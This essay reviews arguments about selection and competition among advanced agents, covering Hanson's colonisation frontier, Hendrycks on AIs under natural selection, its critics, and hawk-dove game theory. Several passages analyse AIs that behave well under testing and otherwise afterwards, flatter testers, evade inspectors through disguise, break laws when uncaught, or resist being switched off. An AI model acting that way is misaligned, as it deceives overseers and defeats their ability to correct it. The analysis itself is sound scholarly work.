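Colonists are also infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. In a steady wave, the value of a landing depends only on its position relative to the frontier, so the same relative position is worth as much 8,000 years later. If the wave moves at an eighth of the speed of light, a project that takes 8,000 years must yield its returns 1,000 light-years further out to keep up. A project that yields returns only at home loses value as the wave moves away. The frontier therefore selects against investments whose returns stay in one place, but not for impatience in general.

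Settlement stops before every oasis is full. Suppose a colony can build at most a million seeds. Even if they all survived the flight, launching them wouldn't maintain the lineage unless at least one in a million could find a free oasis. If seeds choose their targets at random, this implies only that one oasis in a million stays free, or one in a thousand if only a thousandth of the seeds survive the flight. Better information about which oases are free would reduce this fraction further.

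### What the wave leaves behind

Astronomers see a great deal of matter and energy that seems unused. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. This would be puzzling if a settlement wave had passed through the region and left behind civilisations that used everything they could.

In Hanson's model, colonists far behind the frontier should be few, and those who remain should be in a hurry to catch up. They have no obvious reason to send signals to Earth. A project that collects most of a star's light, or mines the star itself, might take too long to give an acceptable return. In *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999), a mailing-list message about the paper, Hanson explains that colonists "burn" whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster in comets than in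 asteroids, for example, a region the colonization wave had crossed might have plenty of asteroids but few comets.

Hanson lists some signs that astronomers could look for, which the colonists have no particular reason to hide. A "wall" of fresh settlement should be visible at some distance, though possibly a very great one. Resources that support fast growth should be scarcer nearby than expected from ordinary physics. There may be rubbish where those resources used to be, including old mines and seed launchers, and perhaps the wreckage of seeds that failed in flight.

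These predictions are hard to test. The wall could be too far away to see, and we could identify missing resources only if we knew which materials the best possible technology could exploit fastest. Hanson also concedes that there is no puzzle if civilisations that spread through space are extremely rare. The silence is compatible with his model but isn't much evidence for it.

The computer scientist Hal Finney objected more directly that even if the first settlers take only what supports fast growth, a second wave could specialise in the star and large planets they leave behind. Hanson agreed, and added that there might be a third and a fourth wave. He suggested that space would eventually fill with life that stays, but that this could take longer than people expect. In an earlier message, he had accepted that mutant "squatters" might follow the pioneers, though he was unsure how much mutation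 to expect.

A slower second wave matters less if it lags far enough behind. If both waves start from the same place and the second travels at 79% of the speed of the first, the second has reached slightly less than half the volume of the first at any moment, since $0.79^3$ is about 0.49. The 1998 paper uses this figure as a guide to when one can reasonably ignore later waves. But the argument concerns the total settled volume, and a second wave can still reach any particular region given enough time.

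Hanson's later work on aliens doesn't use the quiet region. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which by definition clearly change the look of the space they control. In that model, if the sky nearby is unaltered, no such civilisation controls this region.

### The rapacious hardscrapple frontier

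In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson uses the same kind of analysis to imagine the lives of human descendants a million years from now. He estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of them. He uses "hardscrapple" to mean a tough life without luxuries. Frontier colonies grow as fast as they can, regardless of the state of the oasis after their seeds leave. Nobody builds mansions, or planet-sized computers to calculate more digits of pi. He compares frontier life to that of most wild plants and animals, and of the many people in history who lived at subsistence level. He thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

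"Rapacious" describes how the colonists treat resources and doesn't mean that they attack each other. In the essay, defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than sending an invasion force across interstellar space. Colonists at the frontier take unclaimed resources and succeed by expanding fast rather than by force. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might be economically feasible, but they would probably destroy an oasis without winning its resources. If such weapons existed, colonists might hide and choose unpredictable destinations. He leaves out the parasites and predators that might live off the settlers behind the frontier.

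Frontier colonists always aim to keep up, but they change their plans with their circumstances. Before they leave a galaxy, beyond which useful oases become rare, they build up resources and then travel more slowly. Those who have fallen somewhat behind would give up a medium speed for a chance of going much faster, even at the risk of going much slower, because only an unlikely gain in speed can return them to the frontier.

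The largest change from the 1998 paper concerns what happens far behind the frontier. A lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at distant oases to colonists who stay put. These colonists can develop an abandoned oasis and then send seeds to its empty neighbours, so almost every oasis in the region is well developed within a fairly short time. The first to develop an oasis can keep it indefinitely because defence takes far fewer resources than conquest.

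This undermines the 1998 explanation of the quiet sky, since a region the wave has passed would soon be "lively and full". Hanson suggests only that powerful weapons, and colonists hiding from them, might reconcile the two pictures. The same point also limits what we can infer about the winners' values from the frontier race. Selection only weakly disfavours leaving stay-put colonists behind, so their habits could be "somewhat arbitrary". A lineage that wins the race might, through some quirk in how it passes on its values, leave most of its territory to people who like music. Local competition might eventually favour certain stay-put types, but Hanson doesn't try to say which.

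### Prediction without knowing anyone's values

The model can make predictions about the frontier without knowing what the original settlers wanted. Its predictions follow from the frontier condition, how fast colonies grow, how many resources each seed requires and how many seeds survive, as long as there is enough variety for some lineage to find the fastest strategy. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a reply to the computer engineer Wei Dai, Hanson says that property rights would remove the advantage of not needing to know the settlers' values. If rights could change the colonists' behaviour, one would have to know what they valued, and he isn't sure how to predict that.

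Wei Dai had proposed that other colonists in the same area could enforce such rights. Hanson sees a problem with "sooners", settlers who slip ahead of a law-abiding wave. If they already travel at the fastest sustainable speed, anyone who chases them must travel at an unsustainable one, and so loses ships faster than it can replace them. The number of police ships needed therefore rises exponentially with the sooners' lead. If the police lost half their ships in each generation, they would have to start with about a million ships for each one that arrives to catch the sooners after 20 generations, and about a trillion after 40.

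Wei Dai also suggested that colonists of common descent might respect each other's rights across large regions, so that the race took place only along the borders. The interiors might then remain largely untouched. In a later reply, Hanson doubted they would stay that way for very long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

*Against the Empire* (2008) objects that people can already foresee the burning of the cosmic commons, and treats this as a reason to avoid expansionism altogether. Hanson had answered a similar point in *Re: predictions if wave passed here* (2000). He wrote that firms that agree to keep prices high also understand their common interest, but competition still drives prices down because each firm gains by secretly selling for less. A single colonising agency could assign territory and take its time. Several agencies would need some way to bind each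 other, and Hanson thinks this would take technology that projects force farther and faster than colonists can spread, which he finds hard to imagine.

Biologists have seen selection at a frontier in living species. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread through uniform experimental landscapes. In some populations the beetles that travelled farthest bred with one another at the edge, and in others the experimenters disrupted this sorting. After ten generations the sorted populations had spread 8.9% farther, and the distance they covered was 41 times as variable. The greater distance supports Hanson's central idea, but the variability suggests that a frontier could be much less predictable than in his model, where it always reaches the optimum.

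A second experiment, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, found that populations at the edge dispersed more but had lower intrinsic growth rates, possibly because beetles that spend energy on movement have less for offspring. That could still fit Hanson's condition, which maximises speed and allows colonists to sacrifice growth for it. Chance is a bigger problem for his model. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026) reviews invasions by cane toads and other species, and finds bolder and more mobile animals at the front. It also describes repeated founder effects, in which a few early arrivals happen to determine the traits of everyone after them, and "expansion load", a build-up of harmful mutations at the edge. Seeds that can check their own software may avoid the mutations, but not the founder effects if each colony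 has only about one successor.

The model also needs many generations, which may be its most vulnerable assumption. With hops of 100 light-years, settlers take 1,000 generations to cover 100,000 light-years, and a lineage that is 1% faster finishes about ten hops ahead. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's result depends on such short hops. He studies settlers who can launch probes directly at distant galaxies, with few generations on the way and so little opportunity for selection. If one launch covers most of the distance, the values of whoever funds it matter far more than any later selection. The race must also end at some point if the reachable volume of the universe is finite.

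## Whether advanced agents would be subject to selection at all

Hanson's frontier model needs a long series of colonies that resemble their parents, and every argument from selection needs something similar. The technologist Perry Metzger once compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity, because he thought selection would appear wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) quotes him in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* and disagrees, arguing that companies and self-copying machines might undergo very little selection.

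### How much selection is enough

His main tool is an equation by the population geneticist George Price. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right).$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar means an average over the population. The average value of the trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Suppose half of all uploads are thrifty ($z=1$), the other half are not ($z=0$), and the thrifty ones leave 1% more copies. The covariance is about 0.0025, so the thrifty share rises from 50% to about 50.25% in one generation.

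The odds rule gives the same answer, but Price's equation makes it easier to see how selection can fail. The covariance is tiny if everyone has nearly the same trait, or if everyone leaves nearly the same number of copies. It is zero for a trait that helps everybody equally, so a gene that made its carriers save the whole species from extinction would not spread, because their rivals would benefit just as much.

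The simple form also assumes that copies resemble their originals. If they don't, the equation needs a second term:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\delta\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference between an individual's copies and the individual itself. If the copies of thrifty uploads are no thriftier than anyone else's, the second term exactly cancels the first. Learning and deliberate redesign also belong in this term, which is why it matters so much for AI.

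Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes create spin-offs, but they don't pass on their traits reliably, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA copying, by contrast, introduces about one error per hundred million bases per generation. Yudkowsky says that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, which matches the standard formula $2\ln N/s$ for a population of 100,000. Another gene that depends on the first can start to spread only after that, and complex organs require a long series of such steps.

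Yudkowsky thinks the complicated features of a company come almost entirely from the people who designed them, with bankruptcy explaining only a little more. He compares bankruptcy's removal of badly run companies to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that exploded soon after they formed. The stars we see are unusually durable, but new stars don't inherit their durability. One commenter on his essay objected that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another answered that very few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after decades of advocacy. Software agents could presumably imitate one another much more accurately than companies do.

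Molecular-scale self-copying machines would have the opposite problem. They could pass on their instructions exactly for thousands of generations, but might differ too little in copying speed for selection to have much effect. In Yudkowsky's example, a normal device copies itself in 1,000 seconds and a slightly better one in 999.99999 seconds. The better type would need roughly 3,200 years of continuous copying to double its numbers relative to the other. But a single device that doubled every 1,000 seconds would have more descendants than there are atoms in the observable universe after about three days, so the machines would run out of material long before then.

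Yudkowsky imagines durable machines that consume the whole Earth and then hardly ever need to rebuild themselves. Less than one further generation might pass before the Sun dies. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't keep selection going. A large part of the population must also die and be replaced by new machines repeatedly, while the same traits continue to predict success.

However, these conditions are for building complex adaptations, which Bostrom's and Hanson's arguments don't require. Another commenter describes tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one robot has a fault in that circuit and its copies inherit the fault, they will keep multiplying after the others stop. The result could be dramatic even though selection has only removed a restraint. Similarly, the fastest type of Hanson's colonists can exist from the start and only has to become common.

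I think this is the main limit of the objection. Selection can sort existing types much more easily than it can build new ones, and it can sort them quickly if some leave many more copies than others. A type that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals grows from one in a million to half the population in twenty generations. If its advantage is only 1%, it needs the 1,390 generations calculated earlier, and Yudkowsky's doubts about inheritance and turnover apply in full.

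A new type can also die out by bad luck while it is still rare. By the usual approximation, a single mutant with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of taking over. Bad luck matters much less for an upload that already has a thousand copies, or one that can plan and pay for its next copy in advance.

### Exact copying and its limits

Software can reduce copying errors to almost any level. The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it fails about once in a hundred quadrillion. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

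A program can also check a copy of a mind by computing a short fingerprint from all the data in the original and comparing it with the copy's fingerprint. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a random error has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of going unnoticed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both mention encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. A mutant machine would then almost certainly fail rather than work in a new way.

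Machines could still pass on errors even if their instructions stayed perfect. Yudkowsky imagines a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom and so builds another arm with the same fault. He compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. But he sees little reason to expect such a fault to speed up copying.

Larger populations need stricter checks, since even a very rare error will eventually occur if there are enough copies. Each extra layer of redundancy divides the error rate by a large factor, so the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. Random mutation therefore looks like a weak basis for any prediction about advanced agents.

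Exact copying preserves the differences that already exist among agents. Suppose that a thousand people with different tastes upload themselves and every copy is perfect. Selection can then act on a thousand types, each of which passes on its tastes unchanged. New mutations are rare, but inheritance is more faithful than in any living species.

Bostrom thinks this starting mixture would defeat any plan to keep fitness-maximisers from arising. The plan would first require removing everyone willing to copy themselves without limit, and he sees no ethical way to do that.

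New types would also arise after copying. A check that two minds were identical when the second one started can't catch these later changes. An upload may come to want different things if it grows up, hears a persuasive idea or installs a new ability. If it shares parts of its mind with others, harmless modules could together behave in ways that none of them did alone.

Even a small leak of this kind matters when selection favours the new type. Suppose one copy in a million turns into a fitness-maximiser in each generation, and none turns back. Fitness-maximisers would take about 693,000 generations to become half the population if they had no growth advantage, but only about 930 if they grew 1% faster than the others.

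A society could try to keep its members from changing by forbidding experiments, enhancement and social change. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself. He proposes a milder precaution, which he calls a safety pact. Before an upload modifies its mind in some important way, it gives people it trusts the power to undo the change if they think its earlier self would have disapproved. An unmodified copy of the upload could also hold this power. Safety pacts should help against accidental change, but an upload that wants to become more competitive has no reason to sign one.

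Competition may change behaviour even if none of these new types appears, since agents that foresee defeat can give up their pleasures in advance. This doesn't require reliable inheritance or many generations. Bostrom also mentions eudaemonic agents that survive a long struggle by permanently suppressing their inclinations. An outside observer might see only tireless workers, even if most of them would still prefer other activities, such as dancing.

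### Hendrycks on AIs in a competitive market

Hendrycks applies the argument to AIs built by companies and armies, so it doesn't depend on uploads. He starts with variation, the first of Lewontin's three conditions. He expects many AIs to spread gradually, whereas others expect a single system to surpass the rest very quickly. A hospital and an army want different things from an AI, so they will adapt it differently. Groups of varied systems also tend to make better decisions than one system alone, which gives developers another reason to keep several.

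The second condition, that later AIs resemble earlier ones, is easy to meet on his loose reading of inheritance. The third is that some AIs spread faster than others. Useful AIs should spread faster, but so should those that only seem useful and those that their owners find hard to remove. An AI that has become part of a company's daily operations is more likely to be running a year later than one that is easy to switch off.

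These conditions establish only that some selection will occur. Hendrycks's warning depends on two further premises, one of which is that selection will be strong compared with people's attempts to control it. He expects companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AIs because rivals that do so will gain an edge. He also thinks that developers already accepted less transparent systems to get better performance when they moved from chess programs with explicit rules to neural networks that learn for themselves.

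The other premise is that selection will favour selfish behaviour. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second AI may obey the law nearly all the time and still outcompete the first, because it can break the law when the profit is large. Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals help relatives and partners who can return a favour, but humans would not be related to AIs and might eventually have nothing to offer them.

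The three conditions are easy to accept because almost any successful product meets them. Web browsers, for example, vary, inherit features from earlier versions and gain or lose users, all without developing ambitions. The dispute is therefore mostly about the last two premises.

### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of the difference, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding.

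They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on the broad one, which includes deliberate breeding, to show that selection will act on AIs. But his evidence that the winners will be selfish comes mainly from selection in the wild, where nobody chooses the parents.

Boudry and Friederich see being subject to selection as a matter of degree. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in an abstract space according to how closely they fit the standard Darwinian pattern. AI development fits it poorly. Developers take ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent become tangled. They sometimes replace a design completely, whereas living species mostly change in small steps. Above all, people decide which changes to try and which results to keep.

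The word "selfish" causes a similar confusion. The genes of cocker spaniels could be said to use floppy ears to manipulate people into copying them. Boudry and Friederich think this isn't strictly wrong, but that it adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears. Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that even an AI that spreads because it is patient and honest could nearly meet the definition, at least if it takes customers from its rivals. His conclusion is alarming only if selection also favours AIs that put their own survival or power above what people want.

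Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are. If an army selects the most lethal AIs, it controls their reproduction as fully as any dog breeder does, and it gets lethal AIs. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Companies might also produce dangerous AIs that none of them wanted, because each is afraid of falling behind. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to other risky technologies. Flying has become much safer as airlines have competed, since passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

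The encouraging comparison with airlines may not hold for AI. Passengers on a careless airline risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to choose another. A company that uses a ruthless AI to win contracts may keep the profit while most of the harm falls on other people. Customers would then reward the dangerous product, and safety would depend on regulators. Boudry and Friederich admit that regulation may be harder for AI, which has many more uses than a nuclear reactor and can fail in many more ways.

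Engineers don't understand what happens inside large neural networks. Breeders were in a similar position for thousands of years, choosing which plants and animals to keep without knowing anything about genes. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but they were still able to select.

### Traits that breeders can't see

A breeder can select only for what he can observe. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin wrote that man can act only on "external and visible characters". A dog that bites is easy to notice, but an AI that understands how its developers test it might behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

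Boudry and Friederich have two replies. First, an AI that hides its selfish aims already has such aims, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to explain. Second, a truly Darwinian process would have to make AIs gradually more selfish over many generations, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait at any stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. A single AI that deceived everyone could still be catastrophic, but natural selection would not be the cause.

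I think the first reply is too quick. Selection always starts from existing variation, and the initial tendency may be small and need no hidden plan. If testers give higher marks to an AI that agrees with them, they will select for flattery even if the AI doesn't know it is being tested. The second reply is stronger because flattery is very different from a desire for power, and an argument that selection leads from one to the other would have to explain why each intermediate step improves test results.

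### When domestication ends

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. A domestic animal that escapes and breeds without that control has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. When they wrote, people decided which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 was not competing in the wild to produce GPT-5. An AI that copied itself without human supervision would have gone feral.

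Natural selection requires more than programs that spread without permission. Most computer viruses spread this way, but they don't mutate, so they don't evolve. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if copies of AIs varied and competed for computer time and money over many generations, the result could be AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory. The winners use the factory's 3-D printers to make more of their own kind.

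The boundary is less sharp than the word "feral" suggests, because people can lose control of selection while they still control most of the copying. Suppose that disobedient AIs copy themselves 1% faster than obedient ones, and that inspectors delete 2% of the disobedient copies in each generation. Their relative fitness is then

$$1.01 \times 0.98 \approx 0.990,$$

and they slowly disappear. If better disguises let three quarters of those 2% escape, inspectors delete only 0.5%. Relative fitness rises to about 1.005, and the disobedient type goes from one in a million to half the population in about 2,800 generations. In this example, domestication fails when inspectors delete less than about 1% per generation, even though they are still deleting AIs every day.

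Boudry and Friederich doubt that AIs outside human control would return to blind evolution. They argue that an AI that understands itself could choose its successors' features, and would hardly leave them to chance. They point out that humans and their livestock already make up more than 96% of mammalian biomass, so people now influence how most of it evolves. They think natural selection may continue to lose importance as intelligence grows.

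An agent can plan only for the lineage it controls. Suppose that a hundred AIs each design their successors with great care, and that no one has authority over all of them. Some designs will gain resources faster than others and become more common, though nobody has chosen which. In Price's equation, careful design appears in the second term, while differences in growth between lineages still appear in the first. The same is true of companies that breed AIs. If a company selects for docility even though this reduces performance, a less careful rival may take its customers.

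So domestication protects against selection for unwanted traits only if the breeders agree on what to select for, or if something stops careless breeders from growing faster than the rest. Otherwise selection acts on the breeders themselves, as it does on Bostrom's rival powers.

### Is survival the only goal that lasts?

Some people take the argument much further and claim that selection must eventually remove every goal except survival, whatever the designers intended. Suppose that ten equally capable AIs all have the goal of making paperclips, and an error removes that goal from one of them. On this view, that AI will displace the other nine over time because it can put all its resources into survival while they spend some of theirs on paperclips.

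Selection can favor agents that spread, whether or not they want to. An apple tree wants nothing, but its apples still spread its genes. Selection acts on results, and very different motives can lead to the same result. Agents that directly want to spread might do better in a changing world, where desires that once improved fitness can stop doing so. That advantage would come from flexibility, however, and needs a separate argument.

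Selection would favour some other goals more than survival. An AI that cared only about its own survival would have no reason to make a copy that might compete with it. An individual's wish to live can also reduce fitness, since Shulman's superorganisms grow partly because their members accept deletion.

The paperclip example also assumes that the nine other AIs insist on making paperclips now. They could stop until the competition is over and lose nothing in the meantime. If all ten grow at the same rate, the tenth has no advantage. And if the AIs check their copies as carefully as they could, the error that removed the tenth AI's goal might never happen.

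This answer suggests that an agent's values might stop affecting how well it competes. Today they do, since someone who loves leisure will usually work less than someone who loves work. If every agent were patient enough to use Christiano's strategy-stealing and enjoy the proceeds later, this effect would disappear, and the mixture of values at that time might last indefinitely.

An AI that wants paperclips in the distant future can put off making them while it grows, but it can't put off checking that each smarter successor still wants them. These checks could slow its growth, because it may need to test new designs for a long time or reject fast ones that it doesn't understand. An AI that would accept any powerful successor can skip most of this checking. If checking leaves the careful lineage 2% smaller each generation than it would otherwise be, the careless one doubles in size relative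 to it about every 34 generations.

If successors in the careless lineage can turn out to want anything, some will want things that require careful checks, and they will stop being careless. Carelessness can spread only if it passes reliably from one design to the next while other values change. An intermediate amount of checking may do best, but nobody has shown how much, and it probably depends on how fast designs are changing.

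An AI's values would be easier to preserve if its goals were kept in a separate component that stayed the same while engineers improved everything else. Neural networks have no component that clearly plays this role. Even a component designated to hold the goals might not preserve them, because a smarter system could interpret the same instructions differently.

These checks slow a lineage down more if it redesigns itself often. During a period of rapid improvement, careful agents would have to examine one unfamiliar design after another. If technology eventually stops improving, as Hanson assumes for his frontier, they would only need to copy a design they already trust, which takes very few resources with error correction. Competition could therefore reshape values most strongly in the early period, though that period may also have the fewest generations over which small advantages can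 add up.

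## Whether competition favours aggressive strategies

Even if selection acts on advanced agents, it might not favour violence. An "aggressive" agent can be one that expands quickly into empty space, attacks its rivals, or breaks its agreements, and these behaviours don't have to go together. Hanson's frontier colonists race for unclaimed stars without fighting anyone. Hendrycks imagines an AI that breaks the law when it won't get caught, which cheats people but needn't want to destroy them. A power might destroy its neighbour out of fear, without wanting more territory or ever having broken a promise.

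Selection should favour fast expansion, because fitness is a measure of growth. Showing that attacks or broken promises also help an agent grow requires a separate argument. Both can harm the agent that uses them, and the amount of harm depends mostly on what the other agents do. Biologists developed much of the relevant theory while studying fights between animals.

### Hawks and doves

Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together, but a buck won't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why natural selection hadn't produced fights to the death instead. They thought the usual answer, that such fights would harm the species, couldn't be enough, because selection acts mainly on individuals. So they looked for a way in which restraint benefits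 the animal that shows it.

The simplest version of the problem has only two strategies. John Maynard Smith recalls in an interview with Web of Stories that he invented this hawk–dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when both words were popular. Two animals meet over a prize worth $V$. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs $C$. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and two doves share the prize or win it equally often. The average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

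| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and an injury costs 40. In a population of doves everyone averages 5, but a single hawk wins 10 from every opponent. Hawks therefore spread until they meet each other often enough to cancel their advantage. If a fraction $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk averages $-15p + 10(1-p)$ and a dove averages $5(1-p)$. These are equal when hawks make up 25% of the population, and everyone then averages 3.75. They would all be better off in a population of doves, but it wouldn't last, since the first dove to turn hawk would double its payoff.

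When the prize $V$ is worth less than the cost $C$, the hawks' share of the population settles at $V/C$. When the prize is worth more than the cost, fighting a hawk gains more than retreating from one, so hawks take over the whole population. With a prize of 50 and a cost of 40, everyone would become a hawk and average 5, while a population of doves would average 25.

Real animals have more options than this. Maynard Smith and Price's computer model treats a contest as a series of moves. At each move, an animal can use harmless tactics, use dangerous ones, or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning adds 60 points and a serious injury subtracts 100. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a "Mouse", which runs from any danger, averaged 19.5 because it saved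 time and energy, so mice could spread among hawks.

"Retaliators" did much better. They use harmless tactics unless the opponent attacks dangerously, and then they hit back. They averaged 29 points against each other, whereas a hawk among them averaged −18.1. Maynard Smith and Price call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, roughly, no rare alternative does better once most of the population has adopted it. Retaliator meets this definition, though mice do equally well among retaliators. If mice, which never hit back, make up more than 7% of the population, agents gain by occasionally trying a dangerous move to see whether the opponent runs away.

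A population can also avoid fights by respecting ownership. Suppose each agent fights for what it holds and gives way when it is the intruder. With the same prize of 10 and cost of 40, two such agents never fight, and each averages 5 if it is the owner half the time. A hawk among them gains 10 when it is the owner but averages −15 when it intrudes, so it averages −2.5 overall. This convention needs no police, but agents must agree on who arrived first, and the cost of injury must exceed the value of the prize.

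### How technology changes the prize and the cost

An upload with a recent backup loses little in a fight except some hardware and a day's memories. In the hawk–dove game, making injuries less harmful can encourage aggression and leave everyone worse off. With a prize of 10, reducing the loss from injury from 40 to 20 raises the share of hawks from a quarter to a half and lowers the average payoff from 3.75 to 2.5. When the loss is 10, everyone is a hawk, and the damage from fighting equals the entire value of the prizes. Payoffs rise again as the loss falls further, but at a loss of 8 they average only 1.

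Doomsday weapons instead increase the harm from fighting. If the harm from an injury were set at 1,000, hawks would make up 1% of the population, and two hawks would meet in one contest out of 10,000. The population would be close to peace if the weapon harmed only the two fighters. But if it killed everyone, one meeting between hawks would be enough, and the chance of at least one in 10,000 contests is 63%. Selection also does little to discourage these weapons in advance because, as Price's equation shows, harm that falls equally on everyone doesn't reduce the share of those who cause it.

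Maynard Smith and Price mention two changes to their model that would make hawks stable. One is to raise the chance that a dangerous move causes serious injury from 10% to 90%. Whoever strikes first then usually wins, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter attacks. The other is to make retreat as harmful as serious injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only once in its life and whose chance to breed depends entirely on the result.

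Selection might favour aggression after a technological singularity if one agent could disable a rival with a first strike, such as a cyberattack that shut down all of the rival's computers at once. It might also do so if the first power to gain a decisive lead could keep it forever, because backing down might then be as bad for the others as losing a war. Agents that expect a long future with many opportunities have the opposite incentive. Maynard Smith and Price represent a long-lived species by raising the penalty for injury to 500, and conclude that selection would then favour caution even more strongly.

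Other agents can also make aggression less rewarding by punishing it. With a prize of 10, an average penalty of 5 per contest is enough to remove the hawks, because a hawk that always wins against doves then keeps only 5, which is what a dove gets on average against another dove. A coalition that catches one attacker in four would need to impose a penalty of 20. But punishing takes resources, and each member would prefer to leave it to the rest. Once there are no attackers left, willingness to punish uses almost no resources, but selection no longer maintains it, so it may have faded by the time a new attacker appears. The coalition must also identify and reach the attacker, which becomes much harder over long distances.

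### War in a settled galaxy

In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, the writer Phil Torres argues that settling space could make human extinction more likely. The essay summarises a longer paper, published in the journal *Futures* and inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*. Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would diverge as they evolved, redesigned their bodies and minds, and developed their own languages, religions and politics. Eventually they might not understand each other's intentions, or even believe that the others were conscious.

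Such distrust can lead to what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One side arms itself for protection. The other can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms itself too. This seems to confirm the first side's fears, and war can follow even if neither side wants it.

On Earth, governments with a monopoly on force help people avoid this trap. Torres doubts that any government could do the same between stars. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light-years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take some 80 years to get there, and its report would take another 20 to come back. Deterrence could be a substitute, but it works only if the victim can identify the attacker and survive well enough to retaliate. Torres thinks that with billions of species in space, victims would often not know who had attacked them. Defensive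 technology has also lagged behind offensive technology for long periods. Under these conditions, even a civilisation that was only worried about its neighbour's future intentions would have a reason to attack first.

The published reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, disputes most of these steps. Like Hanson, it argues that a planetary system would be far easier to defend than to invade from another star. Defenders would know the area, have short supply lines and be able to concentrate their forces. If they were about to lose, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Invaders would also have easier options, because billions of stars would remain undefended even if colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy.

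Empty stars make the prize in the hawk–dove game much smaller. If an occupied star is worth 10, and the nearest empty one is worth 9 after the extra travel, the prize for fighting is only 1. If injury means a loss of 40, hawks would settle at 2.5% of the population. This protection against aggression weakens as the empty stars run out. The reply also makes an exception for very unequal technology, which its author considers possible between humans and aliens but highly unlikely between two groups descended from humans. Such a gap may be unlikely once technology has stopped improving, as Hanson assumes for his frontier. During very rapid progress, a lead of a few years might overcome a strong defence.

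But the attackers Torres worries about are mostly frightened, so they don't need to capture anything. Devastating a planet could take far fewer resources than conquering it. A one-tonne object at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3,300 megatons of TNT, and unlike a settler's ship, a weapon doesn't have to slow down before it arrives. A weapon launched from 100 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about a year after the light from its launch.

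The reply's discussion of weapons concentrates on the most extreme possibilities, such as the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres had written about. Tearing the Milky Way's stars apart from each other would, by its estimate, take at least tens of millions of years and the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. This is a good reason to dismiss galaxy-destroying weapons, but not weapons that wreck a single planet, which would be enough for a first strike on a civilisation that has only one.

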